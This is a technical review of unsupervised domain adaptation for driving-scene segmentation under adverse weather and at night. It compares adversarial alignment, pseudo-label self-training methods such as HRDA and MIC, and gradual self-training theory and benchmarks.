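### The 2017 Oxford study

Wulfmeier and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of adversarial alignment on real changes of weather and light. They began with a simple task, recognising which of 20 places an image shows, so that they could repeat each experiment five times. They trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on 9,000 labelled overcast images and used 9,000 unlabelled sunny images as the target.

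Target accuracy depended heavily on how training started. A supervised warm-up trains on source labels alone for 15 epochs (passes through the data) before the adversarial loss is switched on, and pretraining starts the encoder from weights learned on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Target accuracy was 52.7% with warm-up only, 72.0% with pretraining only, and 82.0% with both. Over the same sequence, the standard deviation between runs fell from 6.6 points to 2.1. Adversarial training without pretraining did worse than a pretrained network with no adaptation, which scored 68.0%.

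The results were just as sensitive to the weight w. The best minimax accuracy was 76.3%, at a weight of one ten-millionth. Accuracy was 59.7% at a weight of 0.01, and higher weights made training so unstable that accuracy could fall to 5%, the level of random guessing among 20 places. The confusion loss reached 82.0% and was easier to tune. The discriminator worked best on features from the middle of the network, while attaching it to the first layer gave 72.3%.

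The group then moved to free-space segmentation, which marks where a vehicle can drive. They adapted a model from midday to early evening images, with 1,000 training images per domain. The table gives accuracy for the place task and mean average precision for free space.

| Task and change | No adaptation | Adversarial alignment | Trained with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, overcast to sunny | 68.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
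| Places, day to night | 26.8 | 30.2 | 90.4 |
| Free space, midday to early evening | 75.1 | 85.3 | 93.9 |

For sunshine, alignment closed about 70% of the gap to a model trained with target labels, and for early evening it closed a little over half. From day to night it closed only about 5%, and the standard deviation between runs was larger than the gain. The model trained with night labels recognised 90% of the places, so the night images contained enough information, but alignment failed to use it. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggested that alignment might work better through a series of small changes, an idea they developed in their work on incremental adaptation.

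The study's good results are harder to repeat than they look, for two reasons. First, the group compared settings by their accuracy on labelled target images, which a team without target labels cannot do. Second, both domains came from the same routes, so a sunny image of a place had an overcast counterpart with nearly the same buildings. Alignment is much more likely to work when the content of the two sets already matches.

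### Why aligned features can give wrong answers

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a solvable problem that perfect alignment ruins. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct for all source and target inputs, so λ is zero.

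If the encoder adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can separate them. But shifted source inputs have label 1 above 0.5 and label 0 below it, while the target labels are the reverse. Any answer a classifier gives is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input. The bound still holds because the encoder has raised λ from 0 to 1.

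On a street, the same thing would happen if an encoder gave foggy buildings the features of clear sky, and foggy sky the features of clear buildings. If the two classes were equally common, the overall feature distributions would match and the swap would not raise either training loss. The original images satisfied covariate shift, meaning that one labelling rule was valid for both domains, but no such rule would hold for the encoder's features. Good initialisation makes a complete swap less likely, which may partly explain why pretraining and warm-up helped so much at Oxford.

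Even without a swap, alignment causes errors if the classes are not equally common in the two domains. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound for two-class problems:

source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²,

where d_Y is the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains and d_Z is the distance between their features. It applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Adversarial training pushes on this same quantity. *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) notes that the adversarial step minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance, between source and target features.

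Suppose half of the noon images contain a pedestrian but only 10% of the night images do. Then d_Y² is about 0.147, and with perfectly aligned features the two error rates must add up to at least 7.3%. A simpler argument gives a much higher floor here. If the features have the same distribution, the classifier reports pedestrians equally often at noon and at night. The true rates differ by 40 points, so the errors must total at least 40%. (Zhao and colleagues say themselves that their bound is not always the tightest.)

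In segmentation, the effect can ruin the results for one class while barely changing the overall error. Say people cover 1.5% of the pixels at noon and 0.5% at night. A model with perfectly aligned features that labels the right share of pixels as "person" at noon also labels 1.5% that way at night, so at least two-thirds of those labels are wrong. The IoU for people at night can then be no higher than 0.33, although the extra errors affect only 1% of all pixels.

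Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three sets of digit images with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping early would have helped, but neither source accuracy nor the discriminator's loss can be used to determine when to stop. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ. It proposes matching features within each class and letting the class frequencies differ, so that night-time cars would match daytime cars even if one set contained more of them. Since the target images have no labels, any such method first has to estimate their classes or class frequencies, which introduces errors of its own.

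### What happened on ACDC

Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight adaptation methods in 2021, with Cityscapes as the labelled source and all of ACDC's bad-weather training images as the unlabelled target. Every method used the same DeepLabv2-based network. The table gives results for five of the eight methods and for two models trained on ACDC labels.

| Model | mIoU | Pavement | Traffic sign | Sky | Person |
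|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.0 | 26.2 | 27.7 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| AdaptSegNet | 33.4 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| ADVENT | 32.7 | 14.3 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 32.6 |
| BDL | 37.7 | 32.5 | 28.7 | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| CLAN | 39.0 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 32.8 | 42.7 |
| Fourier domain adaptation | 45.7 | 34.7 | 44.9 | 54.7 | 47.0 |
| 100 ACDC labels | 47.1 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 87.7 | 42.5 |
| All 1,600 ACDC training labels | 55.3 | 62.3 | 49.5 | 92.5 | 51.1 |

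Six of the eight methods did worse than no adaptation. AdaptSegNet and ADVENT, two adversarial methods, lost about five points each. AdaptSegNet aligns the predicted class maps and ADVENT aligns maps of prediction entropy, so both align scene layout as well as appearance. Cityscapes shows city streets, whereas ACDC also includes motorways and rural roads. A network can therefore reduce its adversarial loss by predicting a city layout on a country road, which is the kind of error the lower bound describes. CLAN, which is also adversarial but weakens the alignment where features already seem to agree by class, gained one point.

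This explanation fits the scores, but Sakaridis and colleagues did not test it. They ran every method with its default settings, which its developers had mostly chosen for adapting from computer-game images to real streets. The Oxford results depended sharply on w, so poor tuning could account for part of the loss. A team with no target labels would also struggle to tune these methods, though, so the scores are still a good reason to be wary of using them untuned.

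Fourier domain adaptation gained 7.7 points, closing about 45% of the gap to the model trained with all the labels. In separate runs for the four conditions, it gained between 6 and 9 points in each and was the only method to improve on the source model in snow. The change of appearance doesn't account for all of this gain, because the method also uses self-training. The network given 100 labelled images still scored higher overall, mainly on large surfaces such as sky and pavement, but Fourier adaptation scored higher on people and traffic signs.

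These scores are now out of date, and later progress on adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC has come largely from self-training with stronger encoders. Alignment now tends to support a larger method. Such methods use translated or Fourier-altered images as extra training data, and may combine a penalty on feature distance with another source of supervision. Recomputing normalisation averages remains a common first step when a model adapts after deployment.

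A team that wants to try alignment today would be safer starting with changes to the appearance of labelled images, because the labels still constrain what the model learns. If the team also aligns features, it should collect the unlabelled images on the same routes and in similar traffic to the labelled ones, and keep a small labelled set from the target conditions to check each class. Without that set, it could adopt a model like ADVENT's, whose IoU for people fell by more than ten points, without noticing the drop.

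## Training on the model's own labels for bad-weather images

Feature alignment gives a network no information about which class a foggy pixel belongs to. Self-training supplies a guess in the form of pseudo-labels.

In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) describe the simplest version. (VFM stands for vision foundation model, a large encoder pretrained on a broad image collection.) A team trains a source model, freezes it, uses it once to label all the target images, and then trains a new model on both the source and target images. The labels never improve, so the new model learns the source model's mistakes.

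### The training loop

Later methods refresh the labels throughout training. They keep two copies of the network, a student that learns by gradient descent and a teacher whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. The settings below come from *MIC* by Hoyer, Dai and colleagues (2022), who took most of them from earlier methods.

1. Draw a labelled clear image and an unlabelled bad-weather image, choosing clear images that contain rare classes more often than chance would.
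2. Run the student on the clear image and compute its loss against the true labels.
3. Run the teacher on the bad-weather image. The most probable class at each pixel becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Compute a quality weight q, the share of pixels where the teacher's top class has a probability above 96.8%.
5. Cut the pixels of some classes out of the clear image and paste them, with their labels, onto the bad-weather image. Run the student on the mixture. Pasted pixels count fully in the loss, and pseudo-labelled pixels count with weight q.
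6. Update the student, then set each teacher weight to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the student's.

The loop runs for 40,000 steps, all before deployment.

The averaging stops one bad batch from corrupting the next batch's labels. After 1,000 steps, the teacher's earlier weights still make up 37% of the average (0.999^1,000). But a mistake that the student repeats for thousands of steps ends up in the teacher's labels.

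The quality weight limits the harm pseudo-labels do early in training, when most of them are poor. But it applies to the whole image, so it can't distinguish good labels from bad ones within that image. If 70% of the pixels in a night image pass the threshold, every pseudo-label in the image gets a weight of 0.7, including those in a black corner where the teacher's top class had a probability of 40%.

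Every mixed image contains some true labels, so the student cannot lower its loss by merging a rare class into a common one. The mixed images can be unrealistic, with cars in the sky, so the student may learn less about normal street layout from them. Many versions also penalise the student's features for moving too far from those of the original pretrained encoder, which helps preserve general knowledge during a long training run on a few thousand street images.

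### Where pseudo-labels go wrong

Training on pseudo-labels harms rare classes even when the teacher's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the training images contain nine pedestrian pixels for every rider pixel (a rider is someone on a bicycle or motorcycle). In clear air, a distant rider might be 20 times as likely as a pedestrian to produce the pixel values the camera records. The odds of "rider" are then 20 to 9, so the teacher gives it a probability of 69%. In fog, the ratio might fall from 20 to 4, which reduces the odds to 4 to 9 and the probability to 31%. This probability is correct, since 31% of such pixels do belong to riders. But a pseudo-label records only the most likely class, so all of these pixels are labelled "pedestrian", and training on those labels pushes the predicted probability of "rider" from 31% towards zero.

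A model can almost completely lose a class this way. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested variants of their method *Rein++* by adapting a model from images of the computer game Grand Theft Auto V to Cityscapes. When they trained the whole encoder instead of a small part of it, mIoU fell from 76.9 to 71.5. The IoU for bicycles fell from 65.7 to 0.3, which accounts for 3.4 of the 5.4 points lost.

The teacher mislabels dark regions for a different reason. Night sky, trees and unlit walls are all nearly black, so it has to rely on context and tends to make the same mistake in image after image. Averaging over time does not cancel these repeated errors. In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list confusion of sky, vegetation and buildings on dark nights, along with snow-covered pavement, among the typical failures of these methods. Random changes of brightness and colour, a common way to make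 training harder, can also erase what little contrast a night image has, so Hoyer and colleagues switched them off when the target included night. Another option is to adapt the model to dusk before night, so that the teacher never has to label images very unlike those it already handles.

### DACS, DAFormer, HRDA and MIC

DACS (2021) introduced pasting source classes onto target images. DAFormer (2022) replaced the older convolutional network with a transformer encoder and a new decoder, and added the rare-class sampling and the penalty on feature distance. HRDA (2022) added full-resolution images, combining a large, coarse crop that shows the layout with a small, sharp crop that shows the detail, which matters for distant signs and people.

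MIC (masked image consistency) hides 70% of each target image under squares 64 pixels wide. The teacher labels the complete image, and the student is trained to match those labels everywhere, including under the squares. This requires the student to learn how scenes are laid out, for example that the surface beyond a kerb is usually pavement. Learning layout helps in bad weather, which obscures texture more often than layout.

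The second column of the table gives mIoU on ACDC's test images after adaptation from Cityscapes. Li and colleagues collected these scores. The last two columns give GTA-to-Cityscapes results from Hoyer and colleagues, where most of the methods ran on two networks.

| Method | ACDC test | Network used on ACDC | GTA to Cityscapes, DeepLabv2 | GTA to Cityscapes, DAFormer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
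| DACS | 41.2 | DeepLabv2 | 53.9 | – |
| DAFormer | 55.4 | DAFormer | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| HRDA | 68.0 | DAFormer | 63.0 | 73.8 |
| MIC (added to HRDA) | 70.4 | DAFormer | 64.2 | 75.9 |

Most of DAFormer's 14-point gain in the ACDC column probably came from its new network rather than from better adaptation, judging by the GTA results. There, DAFormer's training changes added 2.1 points to DACS with the network kept at DeepLabv2, and switching to the new network added another 12.3. Much of the ACDC gain might have appeared with no adaptation at all.

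HRDA's gain comes more from the method, since it appears on both networks, but three classes account for about 5 of the 12.6 points it added on ACDC. IoU rose from 58.4 to 88.3 for road, from 51.3 to 85.9 for sky and from 30.0 to 62.9 for traffic lights. MIC's 2.4-point gain is the easiest in the table to attribute to a single change, because MIC adds one loss to an otherwise unchanged system. It added 4.3 points on Dark Zurich, a night-only dataset.

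DACS itself improved results on ACDC only slightly. It scored 41.2, three points above the unadapted DeepLabv2 but below the 45.7 that Fourier domain adaptation reached in 2021 on the same kind of network. Self-training evidently needs a reasonably good first set of labels.

### Using matched clear-weather views

Refign corrects the teacher's predictions using ACDC's paired clear-day images, which are much easier to label than the bad-weather ones. A matching network estimates which pixel of the clear image corresponds to each pixel of the bad-weather image, and how reliable each match is. Refign then warps the prediction for the clear image to line up with the bad-weather image and blends it with the teacher's own prediction, giving the warped prediction more weight where the match is more reliable.

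Using clear-day images of the same route helps most with fixed objects such as buildings, pavements and poles, because a pedestrian in the foggy image won't be in the clear one. It also requires a clear-weather drive along every route in the target set, although a team that has followed the measurement procedure described earlier already has some of these drives.

*Ultra* (2026), which couples image restoration with segmentation, outscored Refign on ACDC when both used HRDA as their base, reaching 73.0. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reached 72.9, also with HRDA. So about four years of work on the adaptation method have added roughly five points to HRDA's original 68.0.

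### Intra-class mixing and Rein++

Li and colleagues' method, intra-class mixing, targets large surfaces such as road, pavement and sky. It divides an image into an 8 × 8 grid and, for each of eight such classes, finds the patches that consist mostly of that class. It ranks these patches by the gap between the teacher's top two probabilities. It then copies pixels from the half with larger gaps over pixels in the half with smaller gaps, but only where both have the same label. The student is trained to give the altered image the same labels as the original. Because the layout does not change, cars do not end up in mid-air.

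In three runs of a reduced setup, the method raised ACDC validation mIoU from 62.6 to 64.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Mixing patches between different classes lowered it to 60.5. Choosing doubtful patches instead of random ones added 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

The full system, which used MIC with an encoder from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 75.7 on ACDC's test images. Li and colleagues report that intra-class mixing added 1.3 to 2.0 points over MIC with the same encoder, so that baseline must have scored about 74. The new encoder therefore added 3 to 4 points to MIC's published 70.4. Li and colleagues give no score for the DINOv3 network without adaptation, so the total gain from adapting it is unknown.

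Li and colleagues' method scored higher than the published MIC results on pavement (83.5 versus 67.1) and person (77.2 versus 71.3), but lower on sky (77.4 versus 87.0). They suspect that it is less effective on very dark nights, when sky and trees are hard to tell apart, and attribute most of the gain to fog and snow.

They also present 75.7 as a new record, but Wei and colleagues had already reported 77.7 and 78.4 on the same test in 2025. Rein++ has two stages. Rein-G freezes a large pretrained encoder with 304 million parameters and inserts small trainable modules between its layers, which add about 3 million. It trains these modules and the decoder on labelled source images only. Rein-A then adapts the same small part to the target, using the usual slow teacher, class mixing and masking. It also uses outlines from Segment Anything, a model that finds the borders of objects without classifying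 them.

### How much comes from the encoder, from adaptation and from labels

All the models in the next table trained on Cityscapes labels. The first three score columns show results on ACDC's 406 validation images, before any training on bad-weather images. The last column shows results on the 2,000 test images after adaptation.

| Pretrained encoder | Frozen (validation) | Fully fine-tuned (validation) | Rein-G (validation) | Rein-A (test) |
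|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 56.0 | 63.2 | 63.4 | 72.0 |
| EVA02, large | 59.1 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 74.6 |
| DINOv2, large | 71.5 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | 71.3 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 78.4 |
| Radio, giant | 64.1 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 78.3 |

The encoder makes the largest difference. HRDA's network, trained on Cityscapes without any ACDC images, scores 59.7 on the validation set. A frozen DINOv2 with only a decoder trained on top scores 71.5, which is also higher than HRDA's test score after full adaptation. Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee a good score, though, since a frozen CLIP does worse than HRDA. Freezing isn't always best either, since fine-tuning everything raised CLIP's score by seven points. It lowered DINOv2's by more than two, presumably by overwriting useful features.

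The additional gain from adaptation is much less certain. Scores in the Rein-A column are 5.8 to 8.6 points higher than those in the Rein-G column, with the largest difference for the weakest encoder, but the two columns use different sets of images. Wei and colleagues also ran Rein-G on the test set, where it scored 77.6 without training on any bad-weather images (70.6 at night, 76.4 in fog, 78.2 in rain and 79.5 in snow). They do not name the encoder for that run. If it was the large DINOv2, adaptation added 0.1 points.

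The two readings are hard to reconcile. The test images don't seem to be easier, since *Ultra* scored 73.0 on both sets and the self-paced method's two scores were 0.2 apart. The test run used a larger batch than the standard settings, and differences in training may explain part of the gap. A separate experiment on loss weights lists an adapted validation score of 76.9, five points above Rein-G, but that number is identical to the GTA-to-Cityscapes score and may be captioned wrongly. For a strong encoder, adapting to ACDC could add anywhere from almost nothing to about six points. Narrowing that range would require a before-and-after test on the same images with the same training settings.

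There is also no score for a DINOv2 model trained on ACDC's labels, so it is unknown how much labels would add beyond adaptation. HRNet and the network that Leta and colleagues built both reached about 75 with all the training labels. An adapted DINOv2 scores higher, but it is a far larger model with far broader pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of labels.

The closest matched comparison adapts models from computer-generated images to Cityscapes. Using a large DINOv2, Englert and colleagues report 79.7 mIoU from training on three synthetic datasets and 85.0 from training on all the Cityscapes labels. With strong synthetic data, adaptation closed about 2 points of that gap, and adaptation plus one-sixteenth of the labels, about 186 images, closed all of it. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene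 parsing*, put labelling time at about 1.5 hours per image in normal conditions, or 280 hours for that small set. At ACDC's 3.3 hours per image, it would take more than 600. These results don't test whether so few labels would help as much in fog or at night, but my first guess is that a small labelled set would gain the remaining points with the least labelling.

### More pretraining or more adaptation

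The argument for relying on pretraining and varied source data is strongest when a team can run a large model. Englert and colleagues found that the gain from adaptation shrank from 8 points to 2 as the synthetic source data improved, and disappeared when they used more diverse real source data. A broadly trained model also covers conditions that nobody collected images for. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* by Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) reports that, at equal model size, an adapted foundation model beat the best earlier adapted model by 1.2 points on the target, but by 6.1 points on data outside both the source and the target.

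Adaptation is still useful because web-scale collections contain relatively little bad weather. Li and colleagues found that MIC with a DINOv3 encoder still confused sky with road in fog and snow. Unlabelled images from the team's own cameras address this gap directly, and more arrive all the time. In *VFM-UDA++*, Englert and Dubbelman (2025) gained a further 2.4 points by using more source and target data, whereas earlier methods without foundation models did not improve with more data.

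Adaptation takes a modest amount of computing. Rein-A took 16.7 hours to adapt the large DINOv2 model on one data-centre graphics card. Each adapted version adds only 0.09 GB of storage, so a team could keep one for night and another for snow.

The choice of method may depend on how large a model the vehicle can run. Leta and colleagues point out that the HRDA and MIC papers use encoders of more than 85 million parameters and report no speeds on in-vehicle hardware. Leta and colleagues' own real-time networks have between 5 and 40 million parameters. A small network cannot hold everything a foundation model learned. A sensible compromise is to run the large model offline as the teacher and train the small one on its pseudo-labels, although the small model would then also learn the large one's mistakes about dark skies.

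Li and colleagues chose the settings behind these results using ACDC's labelled validation images, which took about 1,340 hours to annotate. Their tuning, like that in the Oxford study, was therefore not fully unsupervised.

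## Adapting in small steps as conditions change

A teacher model trained on noon images labels dusk images fairly well and midnight images badly. Gradual domain adaptation therefore trains on the dusk labels first, uses the resulting model to label somewhat darker images, and repeats the process until it reaches night. Each later round gets better labels than the noon model could have supplied, but mistakes from the previous round carry over. Whether this helps depends largely on the size of the steps.

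### A worked example

Suppose a classifier receives one number per image. In the source domain, class A is spread evenly from −3 to −1, class B is spread evenly from 1 to 3, and the threshold is 0. Both classes then drift right by 4, so A spans 1 to 3 and B spans 5 to 7. The old threshold now assigns every point to B, and accuracy falls to 50%. Self-training on the final data cannot help, because every pseudo-label is B.

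Suppose the same drift happens in five steps of 0.8, with unlabelled data at each step. After the first step, A runs from −2.2 to −0.2 and B from 1.8 to 3.8, so the threshold at 0 still labels every point correctly. Refitting the threshold to the widest gap between the two labelled groups moves it to the midpoint, 0.8. Four more rounds move it to 4, with accuracy still at 100%.

Steps of 1.5 are too large. After the first step, A runs from −1.5 to 0.5, and the threshold at 0 wrongly labels a quarter of it B. The two labelled groups now touch at 0, so refitting leaves the threshold where it was. After the second step, A runs from 0 to 2, and the classifier labels all of it B. Further steps can't fix this because no point is labelled A any more.

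Any step below 1 is safe here, since 1 is the distance from the threshold to the nearest point on either side. Refitting matters as much as step size, because a threshold left at 0 would mislabel 30% of A at the second step of 0.8, even though it also fits the first set of pseudo-labels perfectly.

An engineer could spot this failure without true labels, because the share of points the model assigns to B rises from 50% to 62.5% and then to 100%. On a street, a similar shift could also come from a real change in the mix of objects.

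### Following a camera frame by frame

Continuous manifold adaptation, a 2014 method for traffic cameras by Hoffman and colleagues, adapts one frame at a time, which is about the smallest step possible. It summarises recent images by a subspace, a small set of directions along which their features vary most. For each new frame, the method rotates the subspace slightly to fit better, with a penalty that discourages large rotations. It then uses the subspace to map the labelled source features and the new frame into comparable coordinates, where a classifier trained on the source can work.

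The features stay fixed, so each update takes little compute. However, the method can only correct changes that a linear map of those features can express.

### Incremental adversarial adaptation

Wulfmeier and colleagues applied the same idea to a deep network whose features can change. Their method uses a discriminator and the confusion loss, as in ordinary adversarial alignment, but spreads the alignment over a series of target domains:

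1. Train an encoder and a segmentation head on labelled source images, then freeze both.
2. Copy the source encoder to create a target encoder.
3. Fill a buffer with unlabelled images from the current conditions, and use them to train the target encoder against the discriminator.
4. When conditions change, refill the buffer and continue from the current target encoder and discriminator.

After deployment, the target encoder feeds the frozen head. Each adaptation step compares the new features with the original source features, so the method doesn't pass pseudo-labels from one domain to the next. Like any feature alignment, it can still match the wrong classes. Small steps probably make this less likely, because the features of each class start close to where they should end up.

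Step 3 needs source features for comparison, so the vehicle would have to carry the source images. To avoid this, the group trained a generator before deployment to turn random noise into artificial source features. The storage needed no longer depends on the size of the source dataset.

The real-world test used five drives from the Oxford RobotCar dataset, recorded on different days and at times from morning to night, with about 2,000 images each. The task was to mark the drivable path using ENet, a small network. An automatic procedure produced the labels for this task instead of annotators. The table gives mean average precision.

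| Method | Morning | Midday | Afternoon | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 91.62 | 90.70 | 89.10 | 87.08 | 76.27 |
| One step | – | – | – | – | 78.67 |
| One step, all domains pooled | – | – | – | – | 78.83 |
| Incremental | 91.60 | 91.05 | 89.91 | 89.01 | 80.21 |
| Incremental with generator | 91.77 | 90.50 | 89.53 | 87.34 | 79.37 |

At night, adapting in one step gained 2.4 points and adapting incrementally gained 3.9. The pooled model is a useful control because it used the same unlabelled images without their order. It gained only 0.16 points over adapting to night alone, so little of the incremental method's advantage comes from the extra images. The generator reduced the gain by 0.8 points at night, but eliminated most of the gain in the evening.

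These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. In the group's earlier place-recognition study, accuracy varied by about two points between runs even with the best settings. That was a different task, but the variation suggests that a 1.5-point advantage over one-step adaptation could be partly chance. Five drives on different days are also only a rough substitute for one continuous evening.

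The last step was not small either, because the street lights came on between the evening and night drives and abruptly changed the scene. Wulfmeier and colleagues expect a larger benefit from smoother changes, and their test on handwritten digits gives some support. They squashed the digits in stages to half their height. Accuracy on the final digits was 84.1% without adaptation, 87.1% when adapting in one step, 87.6% with all stages pooled and 89.9% when adapting one stage at a time. In a harder version that squashed the digits to 30% of their height, accuracy improved as they added stages, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 20 stages.

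Each update took about 26 minutes on a desktop graphics card of the time, so the system could run roughly 55 updates a day. Twilight in Oxford lasts about 35 to 45 minutes, so the system could complete one update before dark, and that update would use images from conditions that had already passed. Newer hardware would shorten the delay.

The paper leaves two problems open. An attacker who feeds the system misleading images could distort the model for a long time, not just for one frame. The target encoder may also forget earlier conditions and need to adapt again when they return. Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues (2018) worked on forgetting in *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains*. Their method adapts to one domain after another while training on examples from earlier ones, with the aim of producing a single model for all of them.

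### When the labels stay right, and when errors multiply

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) proved when repeated self-training works. Their classifier is linear and has a margin of 1/R, the intended distance between its boundary and the data. They score it with the ramp loss, which is 0 for points on the correct side of the boundary and at least the margin away from it, 1 for points on the wrong side, and between 0 and 1 for correctly classified points inside the margin.

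The proof makes four assumptions:

- In every domain, some linear classifier has a low loss, at most α*. It need not be the same classifier each time.
- Between one domain and the next, no point has to move further than ρ within its class, and ρ is smaller than the margin.
- The shares of the classes stay the same.
- The data points are not too large on average.

One round of self-training on n unlabelled points then satisfies, with high probability,

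new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

The first term comes from counting wrong pseudo-labels. Only points on the wrong side of the boundary, or close enough to cross it in a move of ρ, can get a wrong label. Each of those points already had a loss of at least 1 − ρR, so their share, e, is at most the old loss divided by 1 − ρR. Wrong labels can make the best available classifier look worse by up to e during training, and can also make the chosen classifier look better than it is by up to e.

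The drifting classes have a margin of 1, so R = 1, and steps of 0.8 give a factor of 2/0.2 = 10. With a source loss of zero and unlimited data, the bound stays at zero for all five steps. But a source loss of 0.1% could become 1%, then 10%, then 100%, even without the bound's other two terms. Smaller steps reduce the factor, but never below 2, so the bound grows exponentially over T steps.

Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, so the result is not just an artifact of a pessimistic proof. Half the points belong to class A and sit at −10. Class B sits at 1, except for a few points at −0.1, which the threshold at 0 misclassifies. A small batch of B then moves from 1 to 0.5 and on to −0.1. Each move is shorter than the margin, and the points still at 1 keep the threshold in place. Larger batches then follow the same path. If the error starts at 1%,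 it reaches 1.5% after two steps, 4.5% after six, 16.5% after ten and 50% after fourteen.

The bound is much better when the data don't change, because the loss then grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds. Even then, one round of self-training can double the loss. Updating a model during a week of steady rain therefore carries some risk, and this theory doesn't guarantee any benefit.

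Errors need not accumulate if the data meet certain conditions. Kumar and colleagues assume that each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, that the clouds move slowly and stay well apart, that unlabelled data are unlimited, and that the first classifier is close to the best one. They show that, under these assumptions, finding the best nearby fit at each step recovers the best classifier every time. They do not prove that ordinary training finds that fit.

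### What the experiments found

The experiments used three datasets. The first was artificial clusters of points drawn from Gaussian distributions, and the second was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, rotated by up to 5 degrees in the source and by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. The third was American yearbook portraits labelled by gender, with source photographs from 1905 to 1935 and target photographs from 1969 to 1973. The table gives accuracy on the target data.

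| Training | Gaussian clouds | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all domains pooled | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order of the intermediate images can matter a lot. On the rotated digits, pooling these images added 5 points over direct self-training, while using them in order added 55. On the portraits, where the change is real and less regular, the total gain over direct self-training was about 7 points.

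Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its labels, was essential. Here it consisted of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and batch normalisation. In a separate comparison, gradual self-training reached 83.8% on the digits with regularisation and 45.8% without it. A model's pseudo-labels are its own predictions, so without regularisation it can reduce the loss by becoming more confident without moving its boundary. This happens to the drifting-classes classifier if its threshold stays at 0.

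Regularisation still made a large difference with ten times as much data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it matters less as the data grow. With 2,000 images per domain, the regularised model scored 93.1% and the unregularised one 55.7%. With 20,000, the scores were 87.4% and 55.1%.

Hard labels helped for a similar reason. A hard label records only the chosen class, while a soft label keeps the model's probabilities. A model trained to reproduce its own probabilities has nothing to learn, because it already does so perfectly. Soft labels gave 44.1% on the digits and 80.1% on the portraits, compared with 83.8% and 82.6% for hard labels. (Hard labels also cause the loss of rare classes described earlier, so a street model needs extra protection for riders and bicycles.)

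The ramp loss matters in the theory because it caps the penalty for any one wrong label. In the drifting-classes example with steps of 1.5, minimising the ramp loss after the first step would mean not fitting the wrong labels, and the threshold would move to between 1 and 1.5, back inside the real gap. Kumar and colleagues show that with the more common hinge loss, which puts no upper limit on the penalty for a badly wrong point, the model can end up wrong on every point after two steps. They add that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimise.

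Gradual self-training barely beat direct self-training, scoring 33.5% against 33.0%, when the researchers replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures in which the share of fully rotated digits rose by 5% at a time. The proportions changed gradually, but each rotated digit was as far from the source as before. A fleet's monthly images would change in much the same way in autumn, because the share of night images would rise but those images would be just as dark. Sorting by month would therefore not give the method the dusk images it needs.

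### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

In practice, using a fair number of steps often helps, which is awkward for a bound that at least doubles with each one. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved an alternative:

target error ≤ source error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + a smaller term of order 1/√(nT), up to logarithmic factors.

T is the number of steps, n is the number of images per step, and Δ is the average distance between neighbouring domains, so TΔ is the length of the whole path from source to target. The T/√n term adds up the sampling errors from each step.

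The argument assumes that the classifier's output and the loss both change smoothly with the input, so if the data move a short distance, the error can rise by at most a constant times that distance. Apart from this drift and the sampling error, the newly trained model performs about as well as the model that supplied its labels, so the old error carries over once instead of doubling.

Kumar and colleagues' example of exponential growth is still valid. They measure distance by the longest move any point has to make, while Wang and colleagues can use an average over all points. In the example, the first batch contains 0.5% of the points and moves 0.5, so the longest move is 0.5 but the average is only 0.0025. The later, larger batches raise both the average and the error, so the additive bound also grows, through Δ.

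The additive bound gives no reason to prefer gradual self-training to doing nothing, because its smoothness argument applies equally to a model that never adapts. That model's target error is at most the source error plus a constant times the direct distance from source to target, which cannot be longer than the path through the intermediate domains. For the drifting classes, the additive bound would allow an error of 100%, whereas the multiplicative bound correctly gives zero. The case for small steps rests on Kumar and colleagues' margin argument and on the experiments.

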